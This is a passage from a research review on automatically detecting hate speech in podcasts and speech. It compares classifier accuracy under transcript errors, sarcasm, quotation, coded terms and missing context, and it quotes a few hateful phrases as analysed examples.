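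The scoring method explains part of this. The classifier labelled many small pieces of each clip separately, and the clip received the most common label, so a clip with one hateful remark in an otherwise harmless minute would be labelled harmless. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante describe a comedy routine about a mute man, which their annotators had labelled hateful. The transcript classifier labelled 40% of the pieces harmless, 40% offensive and 20% hateful, and a random tie-break gave the whole clip the harmless label.

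### Errors in the transcript

Speech recognition can remove words that a text classifier needs, or insert words that nobody spoke. *DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on short utterances from eleven speech databases, one of them drawn from podcasts. The researchers gave BERT models both human and software transcripts, and also trained a model that works directly from the audio.

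| Classifier | Macro-F1 on human transcripts | Macro-F1 on machine transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on speech transcripts | 0.93 | 0.72–0.74 |
| BERT, trained on written comments | 0.80 | 0.67–0.68 |

The model that worked directly from audio reached 0.88. With perfect transcripts, the BERT model trained on written comments scored 13 points below the model trained on speech because of the change of domain. Errors in machine transcripts lowered its score by another 12 or 13 points.

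Ghosh and colleagues also tested the classifiers on harmless utterances that contained slurs or other trigger words. All of them did poorly, and the one trained on written comments did worst. This suggests that the classifiers would also make mistakes on podcasts where people discuss or quote slurs.

However, the transcription software in that study made 27 to 43 errors per 100 words, and newer software can do much better on clear recordings. For *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2024), ten people read out 300 written posts in a quiet room. Transcribing the recordings with Whisper and classifying the text with BERT gave an F1 of 0.75, while a model that worked directly from the audio reached 0.71.

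Models using the transcript were therefore less accurate than those using the audio in one study and more accurate in the other. Better transcription is one likely reason for the difference. Another is that An and colleagues used volunteers reading someone else's words and took the labels from the written posts, so the volunteers' tone of voice could add little. The audio model was, however, better at locating the hateful words within a recording, although its predicted passages still overlapped poorly with the correct ones.

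In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips of real speech from MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech in 30 languages. The clips last only 2 to 8 seconds, and many are fragments of sermons or Bible readings. Whisper's transcripts of 21% of the clips needed at least one correction. If sentences needed correcting at the same rate, about 420 sentences in a 2,000-sentence episode would contain a mistake, though many of the mistakes would not affect the label.

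Bell and colleagues then fed the corrected transcripts to the text classifiers. F1 improved slightly, but the false positive rate on clips that mention a social group hardly changed. This makes sense if the classifiers treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity, because a perfect transcript still contains the word.

They also warn that speech recognition software makes errors when filling gaps in unclear audio. These errors could be harder to catch than garbled text, since an invented phrase can be fluent and fit the topic. Someone who checks flagged sentences against the transcript alone would have no reason to doubt the phrase, so the check has to include listening to the recording.

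### What tone adds

Bell and colleagues also compared two versions of a classifier trained on both speech and text. The version that still received audio had a lower false positive rate on clips that mentioned a group than on clips that didn't, while the version that received only the transcript had a higher one. The audio version had no false positives on clips that mentioned Muslims.

They conclude that audio of the speaker helps a classifier separate a harmless mention of a group from an attack. But Detoxify, which uses only text, also had a low false positive rate that fell when clips mentioned groups. The audio version had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers they tested. A model trained on audio and text may simply work badly without the audio. The study was exploratory and included no significance tests.

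Results from HateClipSeg give some support for the value of tone. Wang and colleagues simulated a live stream, in which the model has no access to what comes next, and got an F1 for offensive speech of 0.58 from audio and 0.46 from text. Combining text and images with audio raised the score only to 0.59. The text model was at a disadvantage because many stretches of these videos contain no speech.

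Ba and colleagues' collection includes thousands of clips that are toxic only because of their delivery, and the team tested whether models could recognize such clips. Of the clips that were sarcastic only in tone, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly classified 62%, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio 31%, and Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio 5%. ToxiAlert, a smaller model that the team trained on the collection, correctly classified 92%.

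ToxiAlert's result may partly reflect the synthetic voices. The team chose vocal characters likely to sound toxic, and a model trained on those voices could learn to recognize the characters rather than toxic speech. The tone-only clips cover just sarcasm, horror and sexual content, so they do not test whether a model can detect contempt for a group in a speaker's voice.

Discrimination, which covers remarks about gender and race, is the toxic category most relevant to podcasts. ToxiAlert put 39% of discrimination clips in the right category, Gemini 36% and GPT-4o Audio 21%. Training on tone therefore gave ToxiAlert only a small advantage over Gemini on the speech closest to hate.

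### Large general-purpose models

Published tests on speech don't yet show a reliable benefit from using large language models instead of a fine-tuned BERT model, although their broader world knowledge should help with hints and code words. In tests by Rehman and colleagues, GPT-4o identified only 12 of the 200 hateful videos from their transcripts and flagged no harmless ones. A GPT-4 model given the videos themselves labelled every video hateful, including all 201 harmless ones.

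Noisy transcripts, which the team blames for GPT-4o's misses, can't fully explain them, since a BERT classifier detected far more of the hate from transcripts. BERT had the advantage of training on labelled examples, and it may have learned clues unrelated to hate, such as transcript length, since the hateful videos had only about half as many words as the others. GPT-4o had no examples to learn from and may have used a narrow definition of hate.

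The ranking of models also changes between datasets. Ba and colleagues found that Gemini separated toxic clips from safe ones in their own collection with 75% accuracy, compared with 65% for GPT-4o Audio. A commercial moderation service scored about 50%, no better than flagging nothing. When they tested the models on part of the DeToxy data, GPT-4o Audio caught 49% of the toxic clips and Gemini caught 29%.

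ToxiAlert, trained on the first collection, detected 81% of the toxic clips in the DeToxy data but, judging from its published scores, also flagged 36% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 700 sentences in a harmless episode of 2,000 sentences.

Developers have since released much stronger models, which would probably score higher. But GPT-4o's 12 correct flags and GPT-4's blanket verdict suggest that the instructions and inputs can matter as much as the model, so a project would need to test the exact set-up it plans to use.

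### False positive rates outside the home test

Few of these studies report a false positive rate for the whole test, but in several cases it can be calculated from the other scores. The last column of this table gives the estimated precision when 10% of sentences or clips belong to the target class, assuming that recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

| Test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 10% prevalence |
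|---|---|---|---|
| Clubhouse sentences, Perspective scores as input | 91% | 3% | 78% |
| HateClipSeg, transcript only | 45% | 18% | 22% |
| HateClipSeg, transcript and image | 67% | 28% | 21% |
| DeToxy clips, GPT-4o Audio | 49% | 10% | 35% |
| DeToxy clips, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 29% | 10% | 25% |
| DeToxy clips, ToxiAlert | 81% | 36% | 20% |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Clubhouse classifier targets hate, while the others target offensive or toxic speech more generally. The Clubhouse result is also the least independent, since the classifier was trained on sentences from the same rooms and the labels are open to question.

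Still, apart from Clubhouse, every false positive rate here is at least five times that of Fernandes's model on comedy subtitles, which was under 2%. The difference probably comes mostly from the harmless material. Sitcom lines such as "Where are my keys?" are easy to recognize as harmless, whereas the harmless clips in HateClipSeg come from videos full of insults and slurs. A political podcast could fall anywhere between the two, and its false positive rate could change within an episode as the hosts move from football to immigration.

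An error rate taken from a benchmark could therefore be badly misleading. In the earlier example of an episode with 20 hateful sentences, raising the false positive rate from 2% to 10% would cut precision from 29% to about 7%.

### What the benchmarks cover

None of these collections combines extremist speakers, full-length episodes and a human label for every sentence. HateClipSeg uses the most suitable unit for its labels and probably includes some extremists, but its longest videos last ten minutes. Clubhouse contains long, unscripted conversations, but most of its sentences have no label.

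| Study | Material | Unit of human label | Extremist speakers | Full-length recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Hateful are Movies?* | Film subtitles | Subtitle | No, actors | Yes, six films |
| Fernandes | Film and series subtitles | Flagged line | No, actors | No, scattered lines |
| Mansourifar and colleagues | Clubhouse discussions | Sentence | Not selected for extremism | Recorded, but only 468 sentences labelled |
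| HateMM | BitChute and Odysee videos | Whole video | Probably some | No, short videos |
| Wang and colleagues | YouTube and BitChute videos | Segment of about nine seconds | Probably some | No, 3 to 10 minutes |
| Rehman and colleagues | BitChute and Odysee videos | Whole video | Probably some | No, about two minutes |
| Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante | Mexican YouTube videos | One-minute clip | Not selected for extremism | No |
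| Ghosh and colleagues | Speech databases | Utterance | Not selected for extremism | No |
| Bell and colleagues | Speech from the web | Clip of 2 to 8 seconds | Not selected for extremism | No |
| Ba and colleagues | Speech databases and synthetic voices | Short clip | Not selected for extremism | No |
| An and colleagues | Written posts read aloud | Post | No, volunteers and synthetic voices | No |

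## Test sentences for quotation, irony and coded language

Diagnostic tests count a classifier's errors on sentences that each contain one known difficulty, such as a quotation, a joke or the word "Muslim". Researchers can then see which kinds of harmless sentences the classifier wrongly labels as hateful, which they can't learn from its false positive rate alone.

### HateCheck

The best-known set of tests of this kind is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). Its 29 tests cover problems identified in earlier research and in interviews with 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. Eighteen use hateful sentences, such as threats or hate phrased as a question. The other eleven use harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants".

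Most sentences come from templates with a blank for a group's name, which the team filled with each of seven groups in turn. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the team dropped the doubtful ones, leaving 3,728. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so a mismatch between their label and the classifier's is nearly always a classifier error.

The team tested two BERT models fine-tuned on tweets, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and a commercial product called SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences each one labelled correctly.

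| Test | Example | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate immigrants." | 89–91% | 99% | 8% |
| Negated hate (harmless) | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 12–13% | 4% | 96% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it (harmless) | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 27–33% | 16% | 80% |
| Hate condemned without a full quotation (harmless) | "You have to stop calling women disgusting." | 29–30% | 18% | 79% |
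| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | A speaker proudly applies a slur to himself | 33–40% | 28% | 19% |

Perspective and the BERT models apparently flagged sentences based on the hateful phrase, without accounting for the surrounding words that reversed its meaning. SiftNinja looks better on the harmless sentences only because it flagged so few sentences overall. It flagged a larger share of the sentences condemning hate (about 20%) than of all the hateful sentences (9%).

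Newer models do far better than Perspective. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four commercial large language models from Chinese developers in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95% and 97%. Perspective's was 69%, calculated from its published 2020 scores.

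Some of the old errors remain. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, whereas Perspective had labelled only 27 of the 173 correctly. MiniMax's explanations mentioned the quotation but still counted the repeated phrase as hateful, which suggests that the errors came from applying a different rule rather than from misreading the sentence. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, raised 13 false alarms on sentences about Black people, 8 of which involved reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song do not discuss negation as a weakness.

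When test sentences differed only in the group they named, a model called Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other six groups. It labelled "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hateful but treated the same sentence about women as personal dislike. DeepSeek's model had a gap of 4.4 points. On a podcast that attacks women and other groups equally, either model would make the misogyny look rarer than it is.

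Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. This did not significantly narrow the gap for women. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants when given it. The reason in its output was that immigrants were not on the list. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave different definitions to three smaller open models, using HateCheck and two other datasets. The choice of definition affected performance, but the effect varied by model and dataset.

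All four models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, nearly ten times as many as expected by chance. Twenty-four of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which the models labelled as hate speech. A researcher who ran several models and trusted the labels they agreed on would therefore count a good deal of ordinary abuse as hate speech.

High scores on HateCheck call for some caution. The sentences have been public since 2020, and developers seldom disclose their training data, so newer models may have been trained on them. The sentences also average only nine words. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score rules out a particular weakness but doesn't prove general strength.

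*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts the test to ten languages. It keeps the condemnations but drops reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents for them. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to Southeast Asian languages.

### Quoted hate

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A speaker who says "Women can't drive" as his own opinion uses the words, while one who says "My uncle thinks women can't drive" mentions them.

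*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it, based on hateful statements and replies that experts wrote to counter them. One reply traces the claim that Jews are greedy to medieval stereotypes. When asked whether each text used or mentioned hateful language, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. When asked whether each text was hate speech, it flagged 9% of the replies. Perspective's identity-attack score flagged 21% of them.

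The errors depended on the group under discussion. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jews but 1% of those that defended women. A podcast about the history of antisemitism could therefore receive more false flags than one about the history of sexism, even if both hosts quoted equally hateful material.

GPT-4 did much better when Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction in the prompt, gave examples, and told it to work through its answer step by step. The share of replies it flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. The test was small, with a margin of error of about five points on the 8.9%, but any project using a large model could easily try the same kind of instructions.

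However, the change could cause errors on an extremist podcast. The replies in the experiment all opposed the hate they mentioned, whereas an extremist host may read out a hateful post because he agrees with it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that speakers can hide their real intentions behind mentioned language. HateCheck does not test approving quotation, so a model could score perfectly on its quotation tests by treating all quoted hate as harmless.

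Quotation is also harder to recognize in speech, because a transcript seldom marks where it begins or ends. Speakers often signal a quotation by changing their voice, and they rarely say when it ends. Suppose a host says, "Listen to what this councillor posted. Immigrants are lazy. They'll never fit in. What a disgrace." The middle two sentences are the councillor's, but a classifier that takes one sentence at a time can't distinguish them from the host's own views. Diarization could separate a clip of the councillor's voice from the host's, but it can't help when the host reads the post aloud.

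In HateCheck, every test sentence that quotes hate speech also contains the condemnation of it. In speech, the condemnation may come a sentence later or consist only of a sarcastic tone, so the error rate for spoken quotations is probably higher than the 16% found on the HateCheck sentences. No published test appears to have measured the difference.

Even if software can add quotation marks to the transcript, they may not help much. In Gligorić and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies with quotation marks and 7% of those without. The percentages imply that only about seven replies had the marks, so the gap could be due to chance, but the team found a similar gap in texts about misinformation. They suggest that writers who quote word for word tend to quote more severe language.

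### Hateful jokes and disavowals

HateCheck contains no jokes because Röttger and colleagues saw no broad agreement on when a humorous statement is hateful. One of their interviewees called it a value judgment. This is a serious gap for anyone labelling extremist podcasts, where joking can be a deliberate tactic.

*Misogyny and Extremism Across Forums, Podcasts, and Manifestos* (Padda, 2026) describes "irony poisoning" in a case study of Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who hosts the livestream *America First*. The term means presenting extreme views through humour, satire and memes. The humour deflects criticism, and repeated exposure makes the views seem normal to the audience, although the study analyses transcripts and so doesn't measure that effect. In January 2025, Fuentes described how to punch a woman and, by Padda's account, immediately added, "that's a joke, kidding".

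The watchdog group Media Matters quotes a longer disavowal, in which Fuentes also said that he opposed violence against women, but reports that he added it later. An automated labelling system that also read the next sentence would catch an immediate disavowal but miss one made several minutes later. KPBS's *How Extremists Weaponize Irony To Spread Hate* (2021) describes a long delay on an earlier show, when Fuentes gave a viewer violent advice about his wife for minutes before saying that he was kidding.

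One can read such passages as insincere speech. The speaker says something outrageous for a laugh, and neither he nor his regular audience takes it as a real opinion. Gavin McInnes, who founded the far-right Proud Boys, defended his group this way, saying that reporters wilfully ignore its jokes and that its members are "funny dudes, not Nazis".

The passages can also be sincere views presented as irony so that the speaker can deny them. The best evidence for this reading is a 2020 video quoted by KPBS, in which Fuentes said that irony provides "cover and plausible deniability for our views" and named Holocaust denial as a topic that needs it. His statement makes his disavowals hard to take at face value, though it doesn't prove that he means every joke and isn't evidence about other hosts.

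The right label depends on what a project is meant to measure. A project measuring what speakers believe should leave out insincere remarks and count deniable ones. If the aim is to measure what audiences hear, it could count both, since a joke can demean people even when nobody believes it. Labeling for this second aim doesn't require first deciding whether the host was sincere.

A single sentence seldom contains enough evidence to measure a speaker's beliefs. A better record would include the hateful statement, any disavowal, and the time between them, so that later researchers could include or exclude the jokes. They would also need to check the host's other episodes, because someone who makes the same "joke" every week and never jokes in the other direction is probably serious.

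A sentence-level classifier scores the violent advice and the "just kidding" that follows it separately, and "just kidding" is harmless on its own. If the advice runs to twenty sentences, the episode could get twenty flags, and the disavowal would remove none of them. That count may be appropriate for Fuentes, but a comedian who performed the passage to mock him would get the same count.

### Sarcastic and implicit hate

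Fuentes's remark was violent if read literally and supposedly harmless as a joke. Sarcasm can also do the reverse and express hostility in friendly words. For example, someone who resents refugees might write that the poor things must be tired after their war and deserve a day at the beach.

For *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 entries of both kinds from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site, and had three annotators label each entry once for hate and once for sarcasm. They then tested four fine-tuned BERT-family models, along with GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which received only a prompt. The last two columns of the table follow from the published scores.

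| Model | Literal hate caught | Sarcastic hate caught | Harmless literal entries flagged | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned models | 66–82% | 29–40% | 9–20% | 9–27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

The fine-tuned models missed most of the sarcastic hate. The large models caught most of it, but they also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm. Many of these false alarms were sarcastic political criticism, which is common in political podcasts.

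If one in ten sarcastic sentences on a show were hateful and GPT-4.1 had the same error rates as in the table, only about 14% of its flags on sarcastic sentences would be correct. The true figure would probably be higher, because Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose discussions where hostility was likely, and harmless sarcasm in those discussions is unusually easy to confuse with hate. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

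Unlike a podcast sentence, however, each entry given to the fine-tuned models came with the title of its discussion, which often named the group. Even so, all four models missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries.

Sarcasm is one form of implicit hate. HateCheck tests a simpler form, with sentences such as "I'd rather die than date" followed by the name of a group. Perspective labelled 85% of these correctly and the BERT models 61–71%, each well below its score for open hatred. These sentences still name their target and express obvious disgust. The implicit hate in the ImpliHateVid videos was much harder to detect, and a classifier that used only transcripts caught less than a quarter of it.

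*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) argues that detectors make errors partly because they treat all implicit hate alike, and divides it into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds. Improving a sentence classifier could not fully solve the problem of detecting the context-dependent kind, because the information needed to recognize it is outside the sentence.

Extra training on sarcasm can help models detect hate speech. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, trained a BERT-based model on sarcastic Reddit comments before training it on hate speech, and its F1 on one hate speech dataset rose by 6%. This gain is useful but small compared with the losses in the Turkish test, where sarcasm lowered the F1 of every fine-tuned model by about 0.35.

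### Coded terms

Dog whistles are coded terms such as "globalist". In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of more than 300 such terms and tested whether GPT-3 could identify them and explain their hidden meanings. GPT-3's success varied widely with the type of term and the group targeted. They also found that harmful sentences containing the terms tended to escape toxicity detection.

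A glossary alone can't identify coded language, because most coded terms also have an innocent use. "Soy" can mean the bean or imply that a liberal man is weak. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) gives the example of "Abdul", a common first name that posters on extremist platforms also use for Muslims in general. A program that flagged every occurrence of these words would also flag recipes that contain soy and people introducing themselves as Abdul.

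The software therefore has to decide which meaning a term has each time it appears. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) treats this as a problem of word senses and uses language models to assemble 16,550 examples of terms in their coded sense. These examples can train or test a detector, but only for terms already identified as coded.

Finding new terms is a separate task. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and from a forum for incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. They used a statistical method to pick out 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and experts on these groups decided which were in-group language. The team then gave language models the same task.

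The best model, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 0.80 on the incel words and 0.64 on the Stormfront words. Part of the difference arose because incels often build new words from familiar pieces, such as "-maxx" and "-cel". Without those words, the best incel score fell to 0.71.

Llama explained more terms correctly when it was given examples of their use. Given only the word and a definition of in-group language, it correctly explained 45% of the incel terms. With ten example posts and fuller instructions, it correctly explained 90% of the incel terms and 74% of the Stormfront terms. But examples only help if they use the term in its coded sense. For one term that is also the name of a helicopter, all ten posts were about actual helicopters.

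Example posts also had a drawback when models judged whether a word was in-group language. Most models found more of the real terms but wrongly accepted more ordinary words. De Kock and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt included the source of the posts. Telling a model that a sentence comes from an extremist podcast might similarly make it better at spotting coded hate but more likely to flag harmless remarks.

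In-group language isn't always hateful. One post in the collection advises readers to "gymcel" to "looksmaxx", which means exercising to improve their appearance. These words suggest that the writer belongs to the community, but the advice attacks nobody. A classifier trained to treat this vocabulary as hate would mistake signs of group membership for hateful content.

These results come from written forums, and spoken language may differ. Much of Stormfront's code consists of acronyms and symbols that people might not say aloud. Speech recognition software could also replace an unfamiliar coined word with a common word that sounds similar, so the classifier would never receive the original term.

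A fixed model gets worse at detecting coded language over time because its training data doesn't include later changes in how words are used. If a group gives an ordinary word a hostile meaning after the data was collected, the model will keep scoring the word as it did before. The opposite error can occur when an in-group word spreads into general slang and the model still associates it with extremists.

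The linguist Ksenija Bogetić, whom de Kock and colleagues cite, describes incel vocabulary as developing "at a rate that almost escapes linguistic description". Further training can update a model. De Kock and colleagues trained a classifier on the forum posts before fine-tuning it to rate how radical a text was, and its macro-F1 rose by as much as 5 points. But such an update covers language only up to the latest post, which in this case was from November 2024. Glossaries and test sets also go out of date, so a high score on old coded terms is weak evidence that a model can label a show recorded this year correctly.

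### From test scores to real episodes

A classifier's error rate on an episode depends on how often each kind of difficult sentence occurs. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless sentences and 16% of sentences that quote hate to condemn it. An episode of 2,000 harmless sentences, 20 of them such quotations, would get about 23 false flags. If the host spent much of the episode reading out and criticizing a manifesto, and 400 of the 2,000 sentences were such quotations, the episode would get about 80 false flags.

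The 16% comes from the diagnostic tests, but the 20 and the 400 do not. HateCheck deliberately includes a similar number of sentences for most of the difficulties it tests, regardless of how common they are in real life. Metin and Keküllüoğlu state that their collection doesn't represent the natural frequency of hate or sarcasm, and they had trouble finding clear examples of the two together. Sarcastic hate may be rare on that site, but a host who uses irony as a method could produce it in every episode.

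To get the missing numbers, listeners would have to mark quotations, jokes and coded terms in randomly chosen passages from the shows themselves. A project that already hand-labels a random sample to estimate prevalence could have its listeners mark these at the same time, as long as they hear enough of the recording to tell whose words they are labelling.

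## Experiments that show a sentence with and without its context

People sometimes misjudge a sentence when they read it out of context, and a classifier that copied their judgements perfectly would copy those mistakes too. Several teams have measured this by having people judge the same text with and without the text before it.

### Sentence labels from a white supremacist forum

In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), de Gibert, Perez and colleagues labelled 10,568 sentences that Stormfront users wrote between 2002 and 2017. To count as hateful, a sentence had to be a deliberate attack, directed at a specific group, and motivated by some aspect of that group's identity. A request for recordings of Nazi speeches did not count because it attacked nobody. A user's remark that he had long hated the comedian Chris Rock did not count because it targeted one person, although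 the team assumed that his motive was racist.

The team then removed very short and very long sentences. Of the 9,916 that remained, 11.3% were hateful. That is close to 10%, the highest prevalence used in the earlier precision calculations, which suggests that 10% is realistic for extremists, at least in writing. De Gibert and colleagues say that almost every comment on the forum contained some hint of racism, but most of these hints fell short of a deliberate attack.

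Another 168 sentences received a separate label, "relation", because they were hateful only in combination. In one example, a user writes three sentences that don't meet the test individually, calling something disgusting, remarking that a woman looks as if she has "some African blood in her", and adding that this is wrong.

These sentences make up about 13% of all sentences that express hate, alone or in combination. A classifier could judge every isolated sentence correctly and still miss them. The share could be higher in speech, because the forum posts averaged only about two sentences, while a podcast host can spread one insult over many sentences.

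The annotators always saw the whole post, and they opened earlier posts in the thread for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8% of the harmless ones, usually to understand unfamiliar slang or to find out whom an insult referred to. These figures understate how often a sentence is unclear alone, since the rest of the post was always visible. The annotators needed earlier posts less often as they gained experience, so some of what they lacked at first was knowledge of the forum, which a classifier might also learn through training.

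De Gibert and colleagues trained three classifiers, all simpler than BERT, on equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences. The best one was right 78% of the time when the data excluded sentences that required earlier posts to label, and 73% of the time when the data included them. These sentences made up about 15% of the larger set. If accuracy on the other sentences stayed the same, the three classifiers got 44% to 55% of the context-dependent ones right, which is no better than guessing. This estimate is rough because the test set had only about 400 sentences.

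One sentence that a classifier missed says that "they" now just need to feed, educate and police themselves. It is an insult if the reader knows that "they" are people of African origin, but it could be harmless in another conversation.

### How often context changes people's labels

The Stormfront annotators always had the surrounding post when they labelled a sentence, so their data can't show how many labels would have changed without it. Three other teams compared labels made with and without context, using online comments.

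For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of online workers judged each comment alone, and a second group also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. With context, the label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), nine to toxic and four to not toxic.

The effect seems small because nearly all the comments were harmless with or without context. The group without context identified only seven of the 16 comments that people found toxic in context.

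Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, used 8,018 tweets from a collection built without searching for offensive terms. Each tweet had at least one earlier tweet in its thread. Workers labelled the tweets with the thread, and about three months later, workers from the same pool labelled them alone. Workers judged 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it.

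Much of the difference involved swearing. In one thread, a user worries about phoning someone who has ignored an email, and another replies, "I'm fucking hanging up now." The reply looks aggressive on its own, but in the thread it is a joke about how the call will go.

Some of the labels changed for other reasons. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed, about 13% of the total. A member of the team judged that the context had been necessary in 55% of these cases. In another 31%, the workers had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and in 14% the tweet was unclear even with its thread. By this count, context was needed to change the label of about 7% of all the tweets, not far from the Wikipedia figure.

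Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found a much larger effect. They used a list of hate words to collect 6,846 Reddit replies. Separate groups of workers labelled each reply with and without the comment it answered, choosing hate, neutral or counter-hate (a reply that challenges someone else's hate). Seeing the earlier comment changed 38.3% of the labels.

"A brick is more effective" seemed neutral on its own, but workers judged it hateful when they saw that it answered a comment about hitting a woman in the face with a chair. Context could also show that a reply was not hateful. Workers who saw no context labelled 19% of the replies that challenged hate as hateful themselves. For the same reason, a sentence-level labeller could wrongly flag a podcast host who angrily criticizes an extremist.

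The next table compares the three experiments. Its last two rows score the labels people gave without context as if they were a classifier's output, taking the labels given with context as correct. Several figures are calculated from the published results, and those for Yu and colleagues compare hate with the other two labels combined.

| | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Menini and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
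|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Previous comment and title | Earlier tweets in the thread | Previous comment |
| Labels that changed | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| Toxic, abusive or hateful when alone | 4% | 18% | 25% |
| Toxic, abusive or hateful in context | 6% | 10% | 28% |
| Precision of labels given alone | 64% | 41% | 64% |
| Recall of labels given alone | 44% | 75% | 57% |

A classifier that exactly reproduced people's judgements of isolated text would have these same precision and recall scores. On the tweets, for example, more than half of its flags would be wrong in context.

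The figures probably exaggerate the effect of context, because people also change their minds when shown nothing new. Working without context, an earlier project labelled 1,931 of Menini and colleagues' tweets hateful or abusive, while Menini and colleagues' own workers labelled 1,472 that way. The two projects used different instructions, so the gap doesn't measure chance variation alone, but it shows that labels can change considerably without any change in context.

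### Why the three results differ

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose comments. Most randomly chosen Wikipedia comments would be harmless in any context, so few labels could change. Yu and colleagues looked for conversations containing hate words, where a reply is more likely to endorse or challenge an attack. They also used three labels, and their figure drops from 38% to about 21% when replies are labeled only as hateful or not hateful.

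Context can make a comment look more or less hateful, depending on how people on a site talk. Friends on Twitter often swear at each other, and a thread can show that they are joking. On Wikipedia, "Great argument!" may be sincere or sarcastic depending on the comment it answers, so context can reveal hostility that isn't clear from the words alone. In Yu and colleagues' data, a fifth of the labels changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out, and the share of hateful replies rose only from about 25% to 28%.

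An extremist podcast could produce errors in both directions, which would partly offset each other in its flagged share.

### Whether classifiers gain from context

Context affects human judgement, but giving it to a classifier has produced much smaller and less consistent changes. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested several classifiers with and without the previous comment. Perspective, for example, scored a toxic comment above a harmless one 79% of the time without the previous comment and 82% of the time with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare for the models to learn from or to affect the test scores much.

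Yu and colleagues had more such comments and found a clearer gain. Their BERT variant raised its average F1 from 0.58 to 0.61 when it received the earlier comment. It caught 62% of the hateful replies instead of 55%, and its precision stayed at 56%. Of the errors they examined that context had fixed, 48% involved replies that lacked necessary information and 19% involved sarcasm or irony.

Menini and colleagues scored BERT against different labels with and without context, so its lower score with context does not necessarily mean that context made it worse. Its macro-F1 was 0.89 on isolated tweets and about 0.76 on tweets with their threads. The labels for the isolated tweets came from people who saw only the tweet and mostly treated swearing as abuse, which is an easy rule for a model to learn. The labels for the tweets with threads came from people who saw the thread and often excused the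 swearing.

The drop suggests that high scores on isolated posts are too optimistic, because they measure agreement with people who, like the model, didn't see the context. It doesn't show that context harmed BERT. A fair test of that would score both versions of the model against the labels given in context.

More recent work has not settled whether context helps. In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about the person who wrote a tweet helps detect abusive replies to it. Their BERT model reached an F1 of 0.70 from the reply alone and up to 0.82 when it also received the earlier tweet and features such as word counts, hashtags and sentiment scores. Adding only the text of the earlier tweet did not improve BERT and made the three other models worse.

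Many of the helpful features described the reply itself rather than its context. A more basic problem is that Perspective produced the abuse labels, although people checked some of them. A model can therefore score well on this test by predicting Perspective's output, whether or not it captures how the two tweets relate.

Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) reported similarly small gains using human labels in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*. They trained four multilingual models on 7,388 English and Danish comment pairs to detect hate, constructive replies and agreement with the previous comment. The best average F1 across the three tasks was 82.0% with the previous comment and 81.6% without it.

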